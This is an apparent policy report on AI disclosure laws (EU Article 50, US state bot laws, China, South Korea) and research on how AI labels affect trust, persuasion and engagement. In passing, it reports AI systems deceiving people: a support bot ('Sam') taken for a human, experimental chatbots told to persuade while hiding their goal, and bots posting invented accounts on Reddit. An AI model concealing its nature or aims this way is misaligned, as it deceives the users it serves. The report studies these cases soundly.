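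| AI-made or altered images, audio, video and text | The provider | An invisible mark and a tool to detect it | Standard editing |
| Emotion recognition and sorting people by biometric data | The deployer, which uses the system | A notice that the system is operating | Some police uses |
| Deepfakes, and text informing the public on matters of public interest | The deployer | A visible or audible label | For text, human review with editorial responsibility |

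The effect of these duties depends largely on how regulators interpret them. The main guide is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

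The Commission says a chatbot can usually disclose that it is AI with one prominent notice at the start, but reminders are likely to be necessary for companion bots and for advice on health or money. The bot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the bot an "assistant" or stating that "Services on this website use AI". Under these rules, Cursor's "Sam" would have needed a notice.

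Providers can skip the notice if the AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission limits this exemption to cases where almost no doubt remains, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. It adds that people can know chatbots exist without recognising one, which fits the Turing test results described earlier.

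The larger gap comes from what the Commission counts as interaction. It excludes recommender systems, text auto-completion and background software that supports decisions, so the chatbot duty does not cover a Facebook feed, the biased writing assistant or a program that scores job applicants. The duty also does not apply when a person properly reviews an AI-written reply before sending it. A clinic could therefore send patients AI-drafted messages without a notice if a clinician really checked each one.

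Feeds fall under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings. They do so in their terms and conditions, which few people read. More practically, the law also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling.

### Marks that people cannot see

The duty to mark content covers far more material than the duty to label it. The marking duty applies to AI summaries and substantial rewrites, but not to spelling corrections, translations or source code. The mark has to be readable by software, so someone looking at a marked picture may not notice the mark.

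Article 50 of the AI Act requires information to reach people by their first exposure to the content. For invisible marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone opens a detection tool to check where the content came from. The marks therefore mainly help people who already suspect AI to trace a fault. They do little to raise *p*, the share of users who are aware of the AI, in the first section's formula. Platforms could inform other users by reading the marks and displaying labels automatically, but the Act does not require this of platforms that only carry other people's content.

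The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to add marks. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that robust marking methods are still limited, particularly for text, and that free-form text cannot carry embedded metadata (information stored in a file about its origin).

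### Deepfakes, news and faces

People must be able to see or hear a deepfake label without using a special tool. The European Commission's broad definition of deepfakes includes realistic images of people who don't exist but plausibly could, and advertising pictures that make a product look better than it is. It does not include images such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Films, satire and other evidently creative works still need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

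The rule for text is much narrower. It doesn't cover novels, most product descriptions or news summaries that only the person who requested them can see. A newspaper can also publish an AI-written article without a label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, not just a grammar check. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

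This exception relies on an editor to check the text rather than on readers to be suspicious of it. Publishers must make contact details for the responsible person or company easy to find, so a reader can report a mistake without knowing that AI made it. But readers cannot see whether the review was thorough. Reviewers can also miss mistakes, as the physicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays did.

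The duty on emotion recognition and biometric sorting is the only one of the four aimed at systems that may run entirely in the background. The notice might be a pop-up before a game that records players' faces, or a sign at the door of an exhibition that sorts visitors by age. The AI Act does not require the notice to include the reason for using the system, although data protection law may.

Private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity do not have to label deepfakes, even ones they post on social media, so a convincing fake can reach a large audience with only an invisible mark. Police may use undercover AI agents where the law authorises it. AI developed and used solely for scientific research is also exempt. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. An experiment like the one on Reddit might qualify, although research ethics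 rules would still apply.

### A voluntary code and an optional icon

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to meet the marking and labelling duties. It calls for most providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. According to Faegre Drinker, signatories must generally offer free detection tools and have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies' systems. The code does not cover chatbot notices or emotion recognition.

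The European Commission listed 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. The 103 organisations that signed the section on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor the image company Midjourney was on the list, though companies may comply in other ways. The section on labelling had 219 signatures, some from organisations that also signed the section on marking. Fourteen of the 219 came from local offices of two advertising businesses, McCann and Universal Media, so the total makes participation look broader than it is. Signing shows only what an organisation intends to do, and national authorities can still investigate whether it does so.

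The EU has designed three icons for deployers to use as labels: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for content that AI partly modified. In user tests, people recognised the basic icon better with a word such as "modified" beside it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. The icons are optional even where the law requires a label.

### Job applicants have to wait

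Article 26 of the AI Act requires a different notice. Organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. These systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The duty was to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most other rules for these systems.

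The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a screening tool from 2026 and never have to send applicants the notice, as long as the tool's design stayed much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The delay also weakens people's right to an explanation. Article 86 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original AI Act, grants this right when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects them. Although the article itself was not postponed, the rules that define a high-risk system were, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on this right before December 2027. Even then, people have to know that AI was involved to ask for an explanation.

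In the meantime, applicants can turn to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Organisations must tell people when a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is based solely on automated processing, and must give them meaningful information about the logic. People can usually also demand human intervention and contest the result. These protections are stronger than notice alone, but an employer can argue that they do not apply because a recruiter made the final choice. Michigan's fraud cases suggest that decisions can be wrong even when a person is involved.

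### State laws for companions, sales and prices

American states have concentrated on regulating chatbots that form relationships with users. Twelve had passed laws on these chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

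All twelve laws require providers to disclose clearly that the user is talking to AI. Some require this only at the start, while others require reminders. New York's law, for example, requires one at least every three hours of continuous use. Washington's goes furthest on identity by also requiring providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human. Several other states apply this rule only to minors.

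The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska define a chatbot broadly enough to include anything that simulates human conversation. But every state except Hawaii makes exceptions for bots with business purposes or other narrow functions. A customer service bot like "Sam" would probably be exempt from most of these laws, although its users had less reason to expect AI than someone who had signed up for an AI companion.

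California's earlier bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. As enacted, the law requires intent to deceive, so it is hard to apply to a company that gives its support bot a human name to seem friendly. It is also hard to apply to a researcher whose bots argue about everyday opinions.

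Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice is unusually direct and appears beside the price. But the law would not have covered Instacart's five prices for eggs if, as the company says, it assigned them at random. Shoppers who see the notice also don't learn what others pay.

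### China and South Korea

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, put more responsibility on platforms than the EU's do. Services that generate content with AI must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible label. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn viewers if they find it. If they don't find it but detect other signs of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI. A service may provide a version without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record.

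China also has a rule for feeds, which since 2022 has required services to tell users that they use algorithmic recommendations and to provide a convenient way to turn the recommendations off. This addresses the problem of the Facebook users in Illinois more directly than Article 50 does, since it combines a notice with a remedy.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and lending. Companies must also label generated content. Failing to give advance notice carries a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

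### From the law to the screen

A notice informs someone only if the law covers the case, the operator complies, the notice stays in place and the person notices it. If each of these happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, the notice would inform about 41% of people.

Under New York City's hiring law, the first two steps can fail together. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to publish an annual bias audit and notify candidates at least ten business days beforehand. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does.

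In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports, and notices from 13 employers, about 3% of the total. The other 97% did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have concluded that their tools were exempt. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Applicants also cannot conclude from a missing notice that no software is involved.

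The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city had done little to resolve this uncertainty. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When auditors called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

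Relying on complaints makes little sense for a law of this kind, because applicants who get no notice have no reason to complain. EU enforcement partly shares this weakness. Anyone can report a suspected breach of Article 50, but people who don't recognise a chatbot won't report it. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, and they have good reason to when AI is hidden.

Where no law requires a label, disclosure can be rare. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers through an AI detector. The detector classified about 9% as partly or entirely AI-generated. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

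Detector errors probably do not change the result much. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about one in ten flagged articles would be a false alarm, and about 85 of the 100 would still be undisclosed AI. The EU's rule might not have produced many more labels, because it exempts newspapers whose editors have properly checked such articles.

Labels on AI-generated images and videos often do not reach viewers. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted just over 500 AI-generated images and videos on major platforms in 2025 and found that only about 30% were correctly labeled. The Washington Post ran a smaller test for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real* (2025), using a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried metadata identifying it as AI-made. Only YouTube disclosed this, in the video's description,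 where viewers had to click to find it.

Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, so they cannot show whether it works. They suggest that marking content at the source will achieve little unless platforms keep and display the marks. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to do this, and China requires something close to it. A 2025 California law will require large platforms to show such information and not remove it, starting in January 2027.

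### What the laws leave hidden

Of the four situations described in the first section, most mandates deal with two: a machine taken for a person and unlabelled AI content.

| Rule | Unknown system | Machine taken for a person | Unlabelled content | Unknown aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Emotion recognition and biometric sorting | Most chatbots | Deepfakes and some text, with invisible marks on much of the rest | AI agents must name whom they act for |
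| EU, high-risk notice | Hiring, credit and similar decisions, from December 2027 | No | No | General purpose only |
| State companion laws | No | Mostly companion bots | No | No |
| California bot law | No | Deception over sales and votes | No | No |
| New York pricing law | Prices based on personal data | No | No | No |
| New York City hiring law | Some hiring tools | No | No | Traits the tool assesses |
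| China, labelling rules | No | Not the main target | Yes | No |
| South Korea | High-impact AI | Generative AI services | Yes | No |

A few rules come close to requiring disclosure of an AI system's purpose. The European Commission expects AI agents, which do tasks such as booking or negotiating, to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. Someone called by a landlord's AI agent would then know whose interests it represents. New York City requires employers to tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics a hiring tool assesses. The AI Act's preamble suggests that the notice for high-risk systems should include the system's intended purpose, but "ranking job applicants" would satisfy this without revealing what the ranking favours.

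A chatbot like the one in the e-book experiment could give all these notices and still hide which books it had been told to promote. EU consumer law covers part of this gap by prohibiting businesses from hiding the commercial intent of what they present to customers. But that rule is easiest to apply when a publisher has paid for the promotion. A shop that instructs its chatbot to favour the books with the highest profit margins may have no sponsor to disclose, and customers who know they are in a shop already know it is trying to sell them something. They would need to see the instruction to know what the chatbot was told to promote, and Article 50 does not require anyone to show it to them.

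## What people do differently once they are told

People can see, understand and believe a notice and still do what they would have done without it. Researchers test for this by giving everyone the same material and varying only what they disclose about it. A few platforms have also required disclosure long enough to show how their customers react.

### Arguments with an AI label

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans rate their support for a policy, read a short argument in its favour and then rate their support again. The study used four policies on which few people hold firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a human policy expert, and some read nothing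 about the author.

The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference to this increase. The labels also did not change how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

Gallegos and colleagues found that 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed it, and 92.0% of the two labelled groups combined believed the label they saw. Among people who saw no label, only 31% thought AI had written the argument, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. The AI label raised the share who attributed the argument to AI by about 64 percentage points, so many readers would not have known AI was involved without it.

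The AI label raised support by an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.73 points to a rise of 1.96. If a label works only by changing what readers believe about the author, the largest plausible loss of persuasion for each newly informed reader is about 2.7 points (1.73 divided by 0.64, the share of readers the label newly informed). Most of the argument's effect would therefore remain.

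The word "expert" may have made this label more reassuring than a real one, which would normally mention only that AI was involved. Older participants were an exception. The argument moved them about 3 points less when they thought an AI rather than a human had written it. The experiment dates from July 2024, and people's views of AI may have changed since.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their chatbot experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. The chatbot argued with each participant about one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade participants with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

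| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label in the EU's style | 13.1 points |
| The same label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label appeared on a card before the conversation and in a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of the people who saw only the label remembered it afterwards. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect on persuasion of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

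But nearly everyone knew about the AI with or without a label, and 29.5% of the unlabeled group remembered seeing a label. The experiment therefore cannot show how a label affects people who don't know AI is involved. Cursor's customers, who took "Sam" for an employee, might have reacted quite differently. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about unaware users, although reading one argument differs from being deceived in conversation.

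The purpose disclosure quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to conceal its goal. People who saw this argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, rather than leaving quickly. However, everyone had to complete two rounds of conversation, so the experiment cannot show how many would have refused to talk at all.

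Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosing a chatbot's purpose, method and concealment together. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its aim is alarming in itself, so a notice from a more open campaign might have less effect. People could also get used to such notices. And an operator could give a false purpose, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

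### Pictures, captions and unlabelled fakes

AI labels have a clearer effect on pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several label wordings on AI-generated images and found that labels generally reduced belief in them. All the images were misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. On a real feed, some AI images illustrate true stories, so labels could also reduce belief in accurate content, and they would not flag false stories that use genuine photographs.

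In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) first held focus groups with 18 people, who doubted how AI labels would work in practice but expected them to help people avoid deception. They then asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge whether social media posts were true. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

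| Post | Correct judgements when labels were present |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People used AI labels on images to judge the accompanying claims, although a label shows only how the image was made, not whether the claim is true. Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images, raising the chance of a correct judgement from 82.1% to 84.9%. But they also made people more doubtful of true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with ordinary photographs.

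Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured how well people told true from false with a standard formula from psychology:

*d′* = *z*(share of true posts judged true) − *z*(share of false posts judged true)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a *d′* of zero means that a person cannot tell true from false at all. The average *d′* was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how sceptical participants were overall, this is roughly equivalent to believing 41% of true posts and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but the labels were supposed to improve people's judgement, and there was no sign that they did so overall.

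People who saw some wrong labels still relied on the labels when judging posts with AI images. A platform that fails to label a fake therefore leads users to make the same mistake.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) measured this side effect. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label reading "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled images by about a fifth as much.

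These figures give a rough idea of how much labelling platforms need to do. Suppose they label a share *L* of AI images. Each labelled image loses 0.27 units of credibility and each unlabelled one gains 0.054. AI images become less credible on average if

0.27*L* > 0.054(1 − *L*)

which is true when *L* is more than about 17%. In Indicator's test of major platforms, about 30% of AI items had correct labels. At that level the average AI image would lose about 0.04 units, compared with 0.27 if every image had a label. This assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many labels people see, and it could well be smaller where labels are rare. The calculation also leaves out genuine photographs, for which extra credibility is a benefit.

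### Readers who think a photograph is fake

News publishers also have to consider whether a label will drive readers away. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article from The Conversation about protests in California. Some saw the original agency photograph, with or without its credit, and others saw a closely matched AI image made with DALL·E, with or without a label. Participants then chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter.

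The image and its label hardly affected whether people signed up. The sign-up rate was 36.5% for the original photograph without a credit and between 37.0% and 39.3% in the other three groups. But people who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was a real photograph. They also rated the site's quality lower.

When researchers asked whether an image was AI-generated, 47.2% of people who saw a real photograph without a credit said yes, slightly more than the 45.8% of people who said yes to an unlabelled AI image. When the photograph carried the photographer's credit, 42.9% still said yes. A publisher that uses no AI images could therefore still lose readers who suspect that it does.

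It is less certain that the belief caused people to turn the newsletter down. The researchers randomly assigned the images but not people's beliefs about them, and they asked about AI only after the sign-up decision. Readers who already disliked the site may have been quicker to call its picture fake. People could also answer only yes or no, so some of the 47.2% were probably guessing.

### The penalty for being honest

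*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025) in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in people and organisations, because using AI made them seem less legitimate. Trust fell less among people with a favourable view of AI. The paper also cites a study in which people preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but this preference weakened once they knew the source.

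The quality of the work does not fully explain the penalty. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, 69 people who knew machine learning rated research abstracts. They could not reliably tell which abstracts a language model had written or edited, and they gave the best ratings to human abstracts that a model had edited. Yet their ratings also depended on whether they believed AI had been involved.

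*The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that readers who were told at the start that AI had created a public health message considered it less credible and retained 17% less of its information. When readers found out only afterwards, their trust in the organisation behind the message fell much more. Readers who received no notice did not suspect AI.

A simple inequality describes the resulting incentive. Let *c* be what an organisation loses by disclosing, *d* what it loses if someone exposes its AI use later, and *r* the chance of exposure. If the organisation cares only about its own losses, it will hide AI when

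*r* × *d* < *c*

If exposure does three times as much damage to an organisation as disclosure, for example, the organisation loses less on average by hiding its AI use whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. That chance is probably low in many cases, because people are bad at recognising AI. A law can increase the damage with fines and the chance of exposure with inspections. New York City's hiring law had penalties but few inspections, so employers had little reason to expect exposure.

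Labels can reduce attention to content as well as trust in it. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes a study that found less engagement with labelled content. People reacted differently to work that AI had only enhanced, because the human contribution was still clear. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of labelling on social media, notes that losing engagement could discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI. Research it reviews found that users generally value labels and would prefer all AI content to be marked. Users' preference for labels therefore conflicts with the interests of the creators who have to provide them.

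Vague labels may be particularly unhelpful. *The Paradox of AI Content Labeling* (Gong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with 760 people that they avoided content with an ambiguous label more than content with a clear label or none. This could be a problem for China's "suspected AI" warnings, which leave the viewer unsure by design.

### What happened when platforms made disclosure compulsory

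Since August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter has required creators to explain how their projects use AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) compared the change in fundraising for AI projects with the change for other projects over the same period. They estimate that the rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. These figures imply that the average pledge fell by roughly a fifth.

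Projects that used more AI lost more. Specific and authentic disclosures reduced the loss, while very upbeat ones increased it. In follow-up experiments, high levels of AI use made people doubt the creator's competence, and cheerful language made them suspect that the creator was misrepresenting the AI.

These results are more convincing than stated intentions because people were spending their own money. But Wang and Liang used keywords to find AI projects both before and after the rule. Creators who chose to mention AI before August 2023 may have been proud of it, whereas some later creators mentioned it only because the rule required them to. This change in who appears in the data could explain part of the fall, as could growing hostility to AI art at the time.

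Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found that negative reviews of games with a disclosure contained more criticism of AI than those of comparable games without one. Some of these players may have been reacting to AI art or voices they noticed themselves, so the disclosure did not necessarily prompt their criticism.

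A comparison of ratings is even harder to interpret. In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026), the share of positive reviews was 11.9 points lower for games that disclosed AI use than for a comparison group. But every game in the comparison group had more than 80% positive reviews, so the researchers do not treat the gap as an effect of disclosure or quality. About a fifth of the games released in 2025 disclosed AI use, but the true share using it was probably higher, because developers report their own use and Valve enforces the disclosure rule loosely.

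Developers complained that Valve's AI disclosure notice alone brought bad reviews, however little AI they had used. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that Valve narrowed the rule in January 2026 to AI content that ships with the game, excluding tools used only during development. Bad reviews for disclosing AI use can therefore lead a company to weaken its disclosure rule, as well as tempt people to break it.

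Results from video platforms are mixed. In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) compared video categories with many AI videos to categories with few, before and after a platform introduced a disclosure policy. AI videos generally received fewer plays and likes afterwards, but labelled ones did better than unlabelled ones. This may be because creators who follow labelling rules also make better videos, and Li and colleagues call their findings preliminary. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. About half of the AI content in its sample had no label.

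Companies set all these disclosure rules. No published study appears to isolate the effect of a disclosure law on what users do. Article 50 has been in force for only four months, and laws usually take effect across a whole country at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Even the Kickstarter study measures whether people paid, not whether they became better at finding faults or getting them corrected.

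### Do people switch off personalised feeds?

The EU requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. This could provide more direct evidence, because choosing that feed is a remedy. *Fix our feed*, in The Brussels Times, cites a poll from before the 2024 European elections which found that 55% of EU residents were uncomfortable with profiling. A campaigner told the newspaper that people could turn profiling off but had to look for the setting.

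Courts and campaigners have since challenged how platforms present the choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta over how hard it was to find the non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram and make it permanent. Meta appealed, but changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). In March, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) filed a complaint that YouTube's option was also hard to reach.

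There seem to be no public figures on how many people use these feeds. The number of people who are uncomfortable with profiling is a poor substitute, since people often leave settings alone. Similar figures are missing for advertising. When Meta agreed to offer EU users a choice of less personalised adverts from January 2026, the European Commission (2025) planned to ask for evidence on how many people took it up.

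*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) cites experiments in which deactivating Facebook or replacing its ranked feed with a chronological one reduced usage and engagement by about 20% to 50%. Researchers arranged these changes, so the experiments do not show how many people would choose them. The drop in usage suggests why a platform might not want the setting that turns off ranking to be easy to find.

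Researchers with access to Meta's data could measure the effect of its Dutch redesign by comparing how often Dutch users and Dutch-speaking Belgians made the choice before and after January 2026. Both groups had the same legal right throughout, so a rise in the Netherlands alone would show how much an easier control matters.

### Which behaviour a label changes

These studies measured different kinds of behaviour, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

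| What people might do | After identity disclosure | After purpose disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Engage or pay | Often less, sometimes no change | Little evidence |
| Trust the source | Usually less | Less |
| Believe or be persuaded | Little change for arguments, less belief in images | About half the persuasion |
| Check for errors | Sometimes more effort, few extra errors found | More arguing back, checking not measured |
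| Use a remedy | Little evidence | Little evidence |

People can decide whether to engage without examining the content. Someone who dislikes AI art needs only the label to skip a Kickstarter project, just as Luo and colleagues' customers needed only to hear that the caller was a bot to disengage. Being able to leave gives people real control, but it is imprecise, because a backer who avoids every AI project also avoids the good ones. Projects with specific explanations had smaller losses, which suggests that some backers discriminate more carefully when they have details to judge.

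Whether an AI label changes belief seems to depend on how much the source matters to the claim. A photograph is evidence that something happened, so labeling an image as AI-generated removes a reason to believe it. An argument for paying student athletes, however, can be equally good whoever wrote it. By the same reasoning, a label should have mattered a great deal to the Reddit users who read invented accounts of abuse, though nobody has tested this. Disclosing an argument's purpose works differently, because it gives people a reason to question the argument whoever wrote it.

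The same notice can have opposite effects in different settings. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied 60 pupils at a Chinese high school. A simple AI label increased their trust in bots that replied to social media posts, but reduced their trust in news with AI images and their willingness to share it. With about 20 pupils in each group, the result is only suggestive, but it is another reason to doubt that labels have one general effect on trust.

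Evidence on remedies is scarce partly because most experiments offer none. Participants can change an answer on a scale, but they cannot appeal, correct the system or switch it off. Negative reviews on Steam are closer to a remedy, since they warn other customers and may put pressure on developers. Another example is the Facebook users in Illinois who reported that they began to influence their feeds after seeing the hidden posts. Those users had learned specifically what the algorithm was doing to them and had settings they could change, whereas an AI label alone provides neither that information nor any controls.

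### A short lesson instead of a label

Unlike disclosure, teaching people how AI can mislead them does not depend on the operator's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a lesson only a few sentences long. It explained that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

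Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed politics with a model that tried to change their views. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48.1% on average, with an uncertainty range of 36.8% to 59.5%. It did not significantly reduce their general trust in generative AI.

That percentage is close to the effect of purpose disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but the average reduction was smaller, at about 2 points on a 100-point scale compared with almost 7. The experiments used different chatbots, topics and countries, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

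In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, some participants saw only the general warning, and others also learned which position the model would argue for. The two versions reduced persuasion by 3.2 and 3.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people must know a chatbot's particular aim before they can resist it. It may be enough to know that chatbots can have aims and what one-sided persuasion looks like. However, the experiment had only 1,216 participants in three groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the extra detail.

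The similar warning in *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect, perhaps because the chatbot there argued against conspiracy theories, often with good evidence. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they caution that warnings may work differently in conversations about facts. They also did not test whether the warning weakened misleading arguments more than accurate ones.

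People also read the warning just before they encountered the chatbot. A school lesson or public campaign would have to work months later, without a reminder, on people who were thinking about something else. An operator could display the warning at the right moment, but that would again depend on the operator's cooperation.

Teaching people about chatbots also cannot replace telling them when they are talking to one. Everyone in Orchinik and Rand's experiments knew they were talking to a language model, so they knew when to apply what they had just read. A customer who thinks an AI support agent is a person has no reason to remember a lesson about chatbots.
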